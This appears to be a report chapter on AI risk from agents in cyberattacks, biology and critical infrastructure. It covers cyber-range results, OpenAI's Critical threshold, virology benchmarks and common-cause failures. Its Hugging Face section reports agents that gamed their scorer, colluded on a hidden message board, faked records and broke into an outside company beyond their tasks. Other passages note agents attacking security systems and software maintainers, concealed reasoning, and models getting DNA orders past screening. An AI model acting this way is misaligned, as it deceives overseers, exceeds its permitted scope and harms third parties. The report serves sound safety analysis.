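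Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The longer tasks should help, but METR had to estimate how long people would take on them, which adds a new uncertainty. Models did much worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

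Figures from everyday work are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's horizons badly overstate the length of real tasks that AI can finish. He says benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. If the working-week figure uses METR's usual 50% level, it is at least ten times the task length that OpenAI's agents manage in practice. Both figures can be correct because the tasks are so different.

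OpenAI's data also allow a rough test of whether the risk of failure is the same for every hour of work. The longer tasks take about twice as long as the shorter ones, so if the risk were constant, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply 0.46², or 21%, on the longer ones. The agents succeeded on 35%. Error correction may explain the difference, although researchers may also have given the agents only the easier long tasks.

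Breaking into a network is more like METR's tidy tasks than like open-ended research, because an attacker usually finds out at once whether a step has worked. Time horizons are therefore a better guide to cyberattacks than to most other dangers.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability more directly by building *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that agents try to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. In the simple formula, those rates correspond to an average reliability of about 96.3% and 98.4% per step. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that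 the later version was better.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported results on a much harder network, which imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a way in. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the American security company SpecterOps helped build the range and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The agents started without login details, and AISI gave them no guidance beyond the goal of gaining control of the company's research network.

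| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 attempts | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass its hardest cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier cyber ranges. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per attempt, 1,000 attempts would cost about $168,000, which a well-funded criminal gang could afford.

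However, AISI had switched off safeguards for the test, so such a gang would first need a model without working safeguards. Zorz lists other limits of the test. No security team was watching for intruders, some standard Windows protections were off, and the software lacked the latest updates. A configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. Unlike most organisations' networks, the test network was small and had no real users or cloud services.

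The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable claim about the models' ability, since a larger budget, better tools or a human guide could improve their performance. But it does not set a minimum success rate against a real company whose staff would respond to an attack. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He adds that Zero Energy may still be more secure than many real networks.

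Tests on real software and hardware show a similar jump with a clearer upper limit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that success on its easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra, and on its hard challenges from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, Elite.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical only if it can work without a person guiding it, so knowledge alone isn't enough. One way to qualify is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. The other is to devise and carry out a complete, new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

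On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, OpenAI believed that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 that became known more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In separate tests led by experts, it found new flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and built working attacks on both.

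These results only partly meet the first condition, because they cover one browser and one operating system rather than "many" critical systems. In AISI's test three months later, agents given a single goal worked out their own route through a hardened network, which is outside evidence for the second condition. That evidence is also incomplete, because Zero Energy was a simulation without human defenders. OpenAI therefore made its decision on incomplete evidence, though proof might not have come until a real attack.

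Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. That makes sense for an agent, which can do damage while it is still inside the company. OpenAI says its safeguards must cover severe harm both from malicious people using the model and from the model taking unauthorised actions itself. Keeping a model private greatly reduces the risk of misuse, but the model could still take unauthorised actions.

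### Why biology is different

A cyberattack can be entirely digital, so an agent can in principle do all of it. CSIS adds that developers train models heavily on computer code, partly because a computer can check whether code works. In biology, an agent can design experiments, but people still have to do the laboratory work. In one project CSIS describes, researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate bacteriophage genomes, then made and tested nearly 300 of them and obtained 16 working viruses. The work required expert staff, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening.

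Extra copies also help less in biology than in cyberattacks. A thousand agents could attack a thousand networks at once, but a thousand agents advising one laboratory would have to share its equipment and staff. Failures also take longer to detect, since a failed experiment may take days to show, while a failed command usually produces an error message within seconds. Autonomy therefore adds most to the biological danger when the user already has a laboratory. Automated laboratory equipment could change that, as Hong and colleagues warned.

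Contagious pathogens remain a deadlier threat than cyberattacks, which are unlikely to cause mass casualties unless they disrupt physical systems such as power or water.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

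On 8 July, OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some tasks were impossible by mistake because the assigned flaw could not be exploited. Agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. One of them set up a message board, and more than 50 others found it within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

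Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But according to their written reasoning, they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not built that check. The flags would have passed from the start, and the agents had no need to attack anyone.

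The agents also divided up the work. One issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort on 11 July, and about 700 agents joined it, even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their tasks. At least one agent declined. The copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong quotes that agent's reasoning, in which it described the activity as malicious.

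Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive, as stated in their written reasoning, was to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. This stated motive may not fully explain the behavior. Greenblatt's summary (2026), also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives two less common reasons: finding solutions to particular tasks, and obtaining passwords or equipment the group could share. Agents created false records in more than 7% of the transcripts, though all of these records were small and easy to notice. Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

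The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which defined the scope of their work and could remove confidential information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and those agents were often unreliable. The inquiry did not cover the message boards that agents had used during training since May, or the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected to the restrictions and called for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have.

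OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. It then paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest training run until 28 August while it tightened its monitoring and security. OpenAI says in its November report on research that the time its staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, with much of the increase after the incident. An unreleased internal model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. Astra had no part in it. The break-in was minor by the severity thresholds in laws and frameworks, but it matters because hundreds of agents cooperated for days on an attack that no person had planned.

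### Early loss of control, or poor engineering?

CSIS describes the incident as an early example of dangerous ability combined with a loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. OpenAI had failed to direct the agents, since they went outside their instructions. An earlier attempt to correct them had also failed. According to a timeline CSIS cites, OpenAI discovered similar cheating weeks earlier, fixed the immediate faults and resumed training, but within days the agents had found a way to communicate again. People did not permanently lose the ability to stop the agents, so the incident was at most a partial and temporary loss of control.

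An essay in Breakthrough Journal blames training and security instead. Its two authors, who say they have no special expertise in AI, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. The agents had learned to cheat because training rewarded undetected cheating. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, huge amounts of computing power and a poorly secured test environment, and switched off its usual safeguards. The essay also argues that every well-known incident has happened during training or testing, and that released models with reasonable safeguards have shown no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment. It compares the tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits.

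*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the main model involved in the breach because it had underestimated what the model could do. Later tests by OpenAI suggested that the safeguards in its commercial products would have prevented the attack.

But the two readings overlap more than the essay suggests. Poor security explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them joined the attack. Faulty training may well explain that, yet a habit a model learned by accident can do as much damage as any other. The aircraft comparison also has a weakness, since a test flight that damages someone else's property is still an accident. The strongest models spend months inside a company before the public can use them, so a safety record that counts only released products leaves out part of the danger.

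Later tests of Astra gave mixed results. OpenAI created a version of the hardest ExploitGym tasks in which an agent could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This suggests that developers can train the behavior away, at least in situations like the one they have studied. However, Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests found Astra exceeding its permitted scope and trying to attack people who maintain freely available software that other programs depend on. Passing a test modelled on one past incident is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave safely in new situations.

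Better investigations could help settle the matter. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* sets out the questions METR wants them to answer. These include which safeguards were active and whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions. METR also wants to know whether investigators can trace the behavior to particular training runs and whether the developer's fixes would reliably remove it. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

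If poor engineering was the whole cause, the behavior should largely disappear once developers stop rewarding cheating, remove impossible tasks and keep their safeguards on. If the incident was an early sign of a wider loss of control, similar behavior should return in forms developers did not anticipate when they made the fixes, including among agents with solvable tasks and in released products. Developers could test this by giving the same model solvable and impossible tasks, with and without safeguards, in secure copies of the original test. They could also compare it with a version that was never rewarded for cheating. The message board's return after OpenAI's first repair does not settle the question, because OpenAI fixed the immediate faults but may have left the rewards for cheating in place.

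The conclusion about motive in the Hugging Face case relied heavily on what the agents had written as they worked. Business Standard relays an Axios report that some advanced internal models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving misleading explanations. If future agents write misleading reasoning, investigators will find it much harder to tell whether an agent was only trying to pass a test.

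## How images, speech and laboratory data change the danger

Autonomy adds less to the danger in biology than in cyberattacks, because people still have to do the laboratory work. A *multimodal model*, which takes in or produces images, sound, video or other data as well as text, might help them do it. Novices benefit most from the model's ability to perceive, because they often can't tell why an experiment failed. The model's outputs, such as maps or diagrams, affect how easily people can follow a plan. Its ability to work with specialist data and tools matters most to people who already have a laboratory.

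### Skills that are hard to write down

Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. Similarly, a recipe that says "knead until smooth" only helps someone who has seen smooth dough. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI can give non-experts biological information, but their lack of tacit knowledge and experimental skill remains a significant barrier.

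A model that can interpret photographs might help novices work out why an experiment failed. Novices often don't know which details to describe, and with a photograph they don't have to choose. If a failure has ten equally likely causes and each takes two days to check, finding the right one by checking in random order takes an average of 5.5 checks, or 11 days. If a model could narrow the list to two from a photograph, the average would fall to 1.5 checks, or three days. If the model misread the photograph, the novice would lose time checking the wrong causes.

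A photograph helps much less with manual skill. It shows the result of an experiment but not how roughly someone handled the sample two hours earlier. Live video could show the handling, but it would help only if the model detected the mistake and could explain how to avoid it.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the best-known measure of practical troubleshooting in virology. The original version has 322 questions, according to *Biological weapons development*, a TakeOverBench page that tracks AI performance. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The questions cover knowledge that competent laboratory workers need but can't easily find on the web, and experts who didn't write them checked them.

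eWeek reported the first results in 2025. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. TakeOverBench later listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%.

The most recent scores come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI developer Reflection published in November with its first open-weight model. Reflection used a July 2026 revision of the test, which has 279 questions. It ran 13 open-weight models on the 107 questions that need no image and left out the 172 that do.

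| Version | Questions used | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2025 | 322, many with images | 22.1% | o3 43.8%, Claude Opus 4.5 48% |
| Revised, July 2026 | 107, text only | 21.1% | GLM-5.2 56.4%, Inkling 1T 55.5%, Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52% |

The experts' scores look low partly because the marking is strict. The models' lead is real, but the headline scores exaggerate it. In Reflection's version, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every correct statement and no incorrect one. Random guessing on a five-statement question would succeed about 3% of the time (1 in 2⁵). If every question had five statements and errors were independent, the experts' 21.1% would mean judging about 73% of individual statements correctly, and GLM-5.2's 56.4% would mean about 89%.

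The rise from 43.8% to 56.4% doesn't measure progress, because the questions changed and the later figure excludes every question with an image. With only 107 questions, each score also has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the order of the top few models means little. The comparison leaves out closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may well do better.

The newest scores therefore can't show how well models interpret photographs. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI reasoning in research, notes that most work on immunity and infection uses only text, with the VCT as a notable exception. It found no research that applied multimodal reasoning models to microscope images. It also cites earlier work in which text-only questions showed the main trends. Text-only scores may thus be a fair guide to whether models are improving, but they are a poor guide to whether a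 particular model can recognise a contaminated sample.

### Live help in the laboratory

In 2024, OpenAI and the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a study of how models such as GPT-4o could use vision and voice to help people with laboratory tasks. Los Alamos said earlier experiments had relied on written tasks and text-only models. It expected to run the first laboratory test of multimodal frontier models, with experts carrying out a safe procedure.

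*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), which Los Alamos published in December 2025, describes a pilot in which novices typed their questions. The study was quite different from the earlier plan but probably grew out of it, since one of its four authors, Nick Generous, had spoken for the laboratory in the announcement.

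While designing the pilot, the team tried a version of ChatGPT that handled video and audio, expecting it to suit untrained people better than text. Volunteers found it distracting and mostly used written instructions instead. The model's explanations of the equipment were also poor, and often included an instruction to press a red button that did not exist. The researchers switched to ChatGPT o1, which seemed to fix the problem, although its long answers slowed people down.

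Ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience then spent about three days getting bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, at least three of the four successes would still fall in its group about 26% of the time. The paper gives totals of four and three after a second attempt, but it reports only one extra success for the internet group, which would bring that group to two. Staff also helped people who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the results are consistent with uplift but the study was too small to establish it.

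The final comparison used text, so it can't show what a camera or a voice would have added. A few volunteers using an early model had trouble with video and audio, which newer models may have overcome.

One live guidance system has produced better results outside biology. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) describes APEX, which overlays instructions and error warnings on what the user sees. Using it, a novice matched an expert's performance in a single session of etching, a step in making very small devices. This makes live help in biology more plausible but does not show that it would work, because etching depends on machines in a tightly controlled room, while cells can die for reasons that no camera would show.

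The scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) mostly imagined help with noticing things. One wanted an extra pair of eyes when something else was going wrong. Another, who worked in cell biology, designed a system that would notice an open incubator door and alert someone in another room. Such a system would help busy, experienced people at least as much as novices.

### Maps, pictures and speech

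The images and speech a model produces probably add less to the danger than better advice would, because they mostly present information that text could also convey. They can still make a plan quicker to understand and help people follow it if they read poorly or speak another language. A map gives everyone in a group the same picture of a place, a diagram can show how parts fit together, and spoken instructions leave a person's hands free.

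Images can also mislead the person who relies on them. People tend to question a vague sentence, but a neatly drawn map looks accurate even if a model has guessed where the roads go. The plans that GAO's investigators obtained from chatbots included a map with misplaced roads. An attacker who visited the site would notice the errors, but the visit would take time and might attract attention.

### Genome models and other design tools

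*Biological design tools* are AI models trained mainly on biological data, such as protein structures or DNA sequences. Some predict how natural molecules behave, and others propose new ones. A *genome language model* is trained on DNA much as a chatbot is trained on text. It predicts which of the four DNA letters comes next, so it can also generate new sequences that resemble natural ones.

Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design the bacteriophages that CSIS described. Of the nearly 300 designs tested, 16 worked, or about 5%. At that rate, testing ten designs would give about a 42% chance of finding one that worked, and testing 42 would give about a 90% chance. The chance of success therefore depends on how many designs a laboratory can build and test, as well as on the model. The success rate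 would probably have been lower without the specially adapted models and computer filtering that CSIS says the project needed.

Using a design tool usually requires writing code, choosing suitable inputs and judging whether the output makes sense. A general-purpose model could take over much of this. The user would describe a goal in ordinary language, and the model would run the tool, check the output and try again. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* uses the term "agentic scaffolding" for software that lets a model plan, operate other tools and act on the results. The paper warns that scaffolding can make a system more capable than the model alone and provide help that the model's own restrictions would otherwise prevent.

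Reflection tested a simple version of this arrangement by giving models standard programming and biology software. One task was to divide ten DNA sequences into shorter pieces that a laboratory could later join. Three of the 13 models passed on every attempt, and 11 solved each sequence at least once. A harder task tested whether models could get DNA orders past safety screening, and the best model averaged 46.2%, as graded by other AI models. Nobody ordered or assembled any DNA. The results show that general-purpose models can use ordinary biology software, but not that they can use a genome model well.

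Models can also learn from laboratory results. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, tested whether GPT-5 could make a standard DNA-cloning method more efficient. Over several rounds of real experiments, GPT-5 introduced what OpenAI describes as a novel mechanism. This kind of help requires a working laboratory, so it would speed up a trained team far more than a person at home.

Experts in neighbouring fields may gain most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A virologist who can't program already has laboratory skills, and a model that runs design tools would supply the computing skills. A programmer with no laboratory experience would gain designs but still be unable to test them.

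### Why design tools can fall outside the rules

California's SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk duties apply to general-purpose models, so they may not cover a genome model, which is specialised and may also be too small. Hindustan Times notes that a fairly lightweight model, trained further on detailed genetic or structural data, can design new bacteriophages or toxins. The newspaper concludes that existing rules target general-purpose and frontier models rather than uses of AI in biology.

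One reason to leave narrow tools out is that anyone who builds a tool to find toxic molecules has shown their intent. That reason doesn't apply when someone causes harm with a genome model that other researchers built to develop medicines.

Testing can also miss the danger of combining the two kinds of model. The developer of the general-purpose model might test it without the design tool, the tool's maker might have no duty to test anything, and someone else could connect the two after both are released. To learn how dangerous its model could become, a developer therefore has to test it with the strongest tools that users are likely to connect.

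Companies that make DNA can reduce the risk, whichever model produced the design, by checking orders for dangerous sequences and verifying who is buying. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI and Anthropic have urged the US government to make such screening universal, but no law has passed. CSIS says an updated federal screening framework, due in August 2025, remains unfinished. Checking orders against known sequences also works less well for designs that differ from anything found in nature.

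### What text-only tests and filters can miss

A dangerous request can combine text and an image that look harmless separately, just as "Is this safe to eat?" means little without the accompanying photograph of a mushroom. A filter that checks only the text can't assess the request, and one that checks each part on its own may miss the combined meaning. DNA sequences cause a related problem because, although they are written in letters, a filter that recognises dangerous requests in ordinary language may not recognise a dangerous sequence.

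Developers test some combined requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on prohibited requests that mix text and images. Astra generally responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the only decline, on hateful content, was small enough to be due to chance. These tests measure whether a model's answers are safe, not how much it could help someone who got past its safeguards. OpenAI also tests for the same difficulty in conversations about self-harm and violence where no single message reveals a harmful purpose.

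Tests of ability have been less consistent. A 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI used virology questions with images, while xAI used a text-only version of the VCT. If a model accepts images, a text-only test measures only part of what it can do. The first version of the MLCommons benchmark also used text prompts.

This gap matters less for many open-weight models because they already answer most high-risk biology requests in plain text, so hiding part of a request in an image would be unnecessary. Reflection measured how often 13 models refused 398 such plain-text requests. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and GPT-OSS-120B 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%.

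Blocking every suspicious image would also stop a lot of legitimate work, because a photograph from a hospital laboratory may look much like one from a weapons laboratory. Anthropic has had this problem with text. Hindustan Times reports that Claude Fable 5 launched with filters that blocked many ordinary biology questions, and that an update in August cut the mistaken blocks by about 85%.

### From correct answers to working experiments

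Multimodality would add most to the danger if it helped people turn good answers into successful experiments, because the gap between the two is wide. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for producing a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean about 34% of the group with the model did. But Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no clear gain in the number of novices who finished the practical work.

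Even writing a plan can be too difficult for most novices. Reflection recruited 20 people without a scientific education and gave them five hours to plan the reconstruction of a known pandemic virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, which had scored 50.5% on the VCT's text questions, more than twice the experts' average. An expert then graded the plans. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam.

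The trial can't establish Reflection's conclusion that neither model gave novices material help, because it had no group without a model and could measure only the difference between the two models. The results were also very uneven, with one person earning about 85% of the Kimi group's total score. An attack needs only one capable person, so a rare high score matters more than a typical score of zero. But nobody tested whether the top scorer's plan would work in a laboratory.

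The case that multimodality makes models more dangerous is therefore strongest for trained people who use them to run design tools or interpret laboratory data. For novices, the idea that a camera could supply tacit knowledge is plausible but largely untested. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same model and the same safe task, and letting only one group use photographs and live video. If 20% of the text-only group succeeded, the trial would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 40% success rate in the other, and the Los Alamos pilot had only five people.

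## How connection to critical infrastructure changes the danger

The danger from a model that reads photographs or runs design tools still depends on a person who wants to do harm. Once a model helps run a power grid or a water plant, people can die because it makes a mistake or stops working.

*Critical infrastructure* means the systems whose failure would quickly endanger people or halt much of ordinary life. Governments' lists differ, but most include power, water, transport, communications, health care and finance. Failures can be deadly even without an attack. Texas officials counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, most of them from cold, after much of the state lost power. That is nearly five times the figure of 50 in the American state laws on catastrophic AI risk.

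*Operational technology* (OT) consists of programmable devices that interact with the physical environment or manage other devices that do, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). At a water company, the controller that opens the valves is OT and the billing software is not. The company can refund a wrong bill, but it can't take back contaminated water that people have drunk. Hospitals have both kinds of system. A bank has little OT beyond its buildings, so its failures cause financial losses before they cause deaths.

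### Attacking infrastructure and running it

AI can endanger infrastructure in two ways. In the first, an attacker uses a model to break into a plant or grid from outside. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, lists helping to disable critical infrastructure "at scale" among the abilities they should watch for. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a malicious program from 2010 built to attack industrial controls. According to Chin, it reportedly destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, but it probably involved no modern AI. AI agents have since broken into AISI's practice networks, but those networks imitated companies, and damaging a plant also takes knowledge of its machinery.

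In the other role, an operator builds the model into the infrastructure, and harm can follow in three ways. The model may be wrong, for instance because it invents a sensor reading or because the plant has changed since the model learned its patterns. Someone may hijack it with a *prompt injection*, which is text the model was only supposed to read but treats as an instruction. A contractor's report could contain a hidden line telling an assistant to mark an inspection as complete. The supplier may also have an outage, and CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with AI that may need an internet connection to work.

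Chin distinguishes between models that succeed at something people don't want and models that fail at something people do want. Developers who test for dangerous abilities are looking for the first problem. A weak model would do well on such a test because it can't help an attacker much, but it could still be too unreliable to run a pumping station. Refusals and account bans can stop an attacker, but they don't prevent a model from misreading a pressure gauge.

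The roles can also combine, because an AI system with a permanent connection to a plant gives intruders another way in, and anyone who takes over the system can control whatever it controls. CISA therefore recommends that plants send data out to the AI rather than give it lasting access to the control network. This is less convenient for operators, since the AI can then recommend changes but can't make them.

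### How much authority operators give to AI

CISA classifies uses of AI by the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial network into levels. Level 0 holds the sensors and motors, level 1 the local controllers, levels 2 and 3 the systems that supervise a process or a whole site, and levels 4 and 5 the office computers. Predictive models, which learn from past measurements to forecast or classify new ones, are typically used at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

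Most known uses of AI in critical infrastructure are advisory. Predictive models estimate when a machine will need maintenance, or warn staff of early signs of trouble so they can check. Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, introduced a generative AI tool at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant to search technical documents. An error in such a search can still mislead an engineer, but the engineer can check the result against the original document.

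Some AI systems act only after a person approves, but that requirement can be temporary. In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common medicines. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system could renew prescriptions without a doctor checking each one. If 250 renewals pass without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. That rate may be acceptable for routine renewals, but it would be far too high for a dam's controls.

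Most systems that act on their own in industry are small. CISA reports that some modern controllers run lightweight predictive models that balance loads, detect anomalies or keep equipment in a known safe state. In finance, trading programs have bought and sold without human approval for many years.

| Use | Authority | Kind of system | Who or what could catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching documents at Diablo Canyon | Advises | Generative AI | The engineer who reads the document |
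| Forecasting maintenance | Advises | Predictive model | Staff who inspect the machine |
| Early prescription renewals in Utah | Acts with approval | Medical AI service | The reviewing doctor |
| Later prescription renewals in Utah | Acts alone | Medical AI service | Pharmacists, patients and later checks |
| Balancing loads in a local controller | Acts alone | Small predictive model | Separate safety equipment |
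| High-frequency trading | Acts alone | Trading programs | Automatic trading halts |

The public record is thin. CISA's list mixes established uses with potential ones and does not name operators, and utilities have security reasons for saying little. Judging by what is public, though, simple systems have the most direct control over machinery and language models have the least.

Simple systems can still do harm when they interact. On 6 May 2010, leading American share indices fell and recovered within half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in value. According to Chin, investigators traced the fall to one very large sell order and the automated selling that followed it. Chin adds that the crash took only minutes, although markets had adopted high-speed trading over years. Each program was reacting to price changes that the others had helped to cause, so the crash could happen without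 any of them malfunctioning.

### When many operators fail together

In a *common-cause failure*, one fault disables several systems that were supposed to be separate. For example, a flood can disable both of a plant's backup pumps if they are in the same basement. The *beta-factor model*, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s, gives a simple estimate of this danger. It divides each system's faults into those that affect it alone and those that affect all the systems together. The fraction that affects all of them is called β (beta).

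Suppose ten water companies each have a 1% chance per year of a serious fault in their control software. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten have one in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. If one tenth of the faults are shared by all ten companies, the chance is at least 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%, or about once in 1,000 years.

| Number of operators | Chance that all fail, independent faults | Chance that all fail, one tenth of faults shared |
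|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | About 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | About 0.1% |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁸% | About 0.1% |

Adding more operators soon stops helping, because a shared fault affects them all, however many there are. Sharing leaves the average number of failures unchanged, at one every ten years across the ten companies, and the chance that at least one company fails in a given year drops slightly, from 9.6% to 8.7%. A regulator who looked only at average reliability would therefore miss that the worst case had become vastly more likely. The worst case is more than ten times as bad as one failure, since neighbouring companies that could have lent water and repair crews would be in trouble too.

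Failures among customers of one AI model are much more likely to be shared than independent. The customers rely on the same trained weights and often on the same data centres, and they may receive an update on the same day. A prompt injection that works against one customer may work against the rest. A shared failure of this kind happened without AI on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on several continents.

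No one has published a reliable value of β for users of the same language model, and it probably varies with the type of fault. For an outage at the supplier, β would be close to 1 among customers who need the connection. For a mistake in the model's reasoning, β depends on whether customers face the same situation at the same time. If the model misread one company's badly drawn diagram, the error would stay local, but during a heatwave unlike any in its training data, it could mislead grid operators across a region. Language models' outputs are also usually somewhat random, so two companies that ask the same question may get different answers.

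Buying from several suppliers helps, but perhaps less than people expect. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 people independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because the programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult. AI companies train their models on much of the same public text, so their models may well share some weaknesses.

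Fallback systems give more protection. CISA wants every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Suppose a shared fault hits all ten water companies and each has a separate fallback that works nine times in ten. On average, only one company then loses service, and the chance that all ten do is one in 10 billion. The chance that at least one does is still 65%, but neighbouring companies could help it.

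The calculation holds only if the fallbacks are also independent. A backup that uses an older model from the same supplier is not independent, and a manual backup needs people who remember how to run the plant. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose those skills. If that happened at all ten companies over the same few years, their manual backups would share a weakness that nobody would notice until the backups were needed.

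### How safe is safe enough for a valve

Safety engineers require more reliability where a failure would cause more harm. They decide how rarely people can tolerate that harm, then work back to the reliability that the protective system needs. The international standard IEC 61508 groups these requirements into four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs. Each level has one numerical target for protection that acts only in an emergency, such as an automatic shutdown, and another for systems in frequent or constant use.

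| Level | Chance of failing when an emergency occurs | Dangerous failures per hour in constant use |
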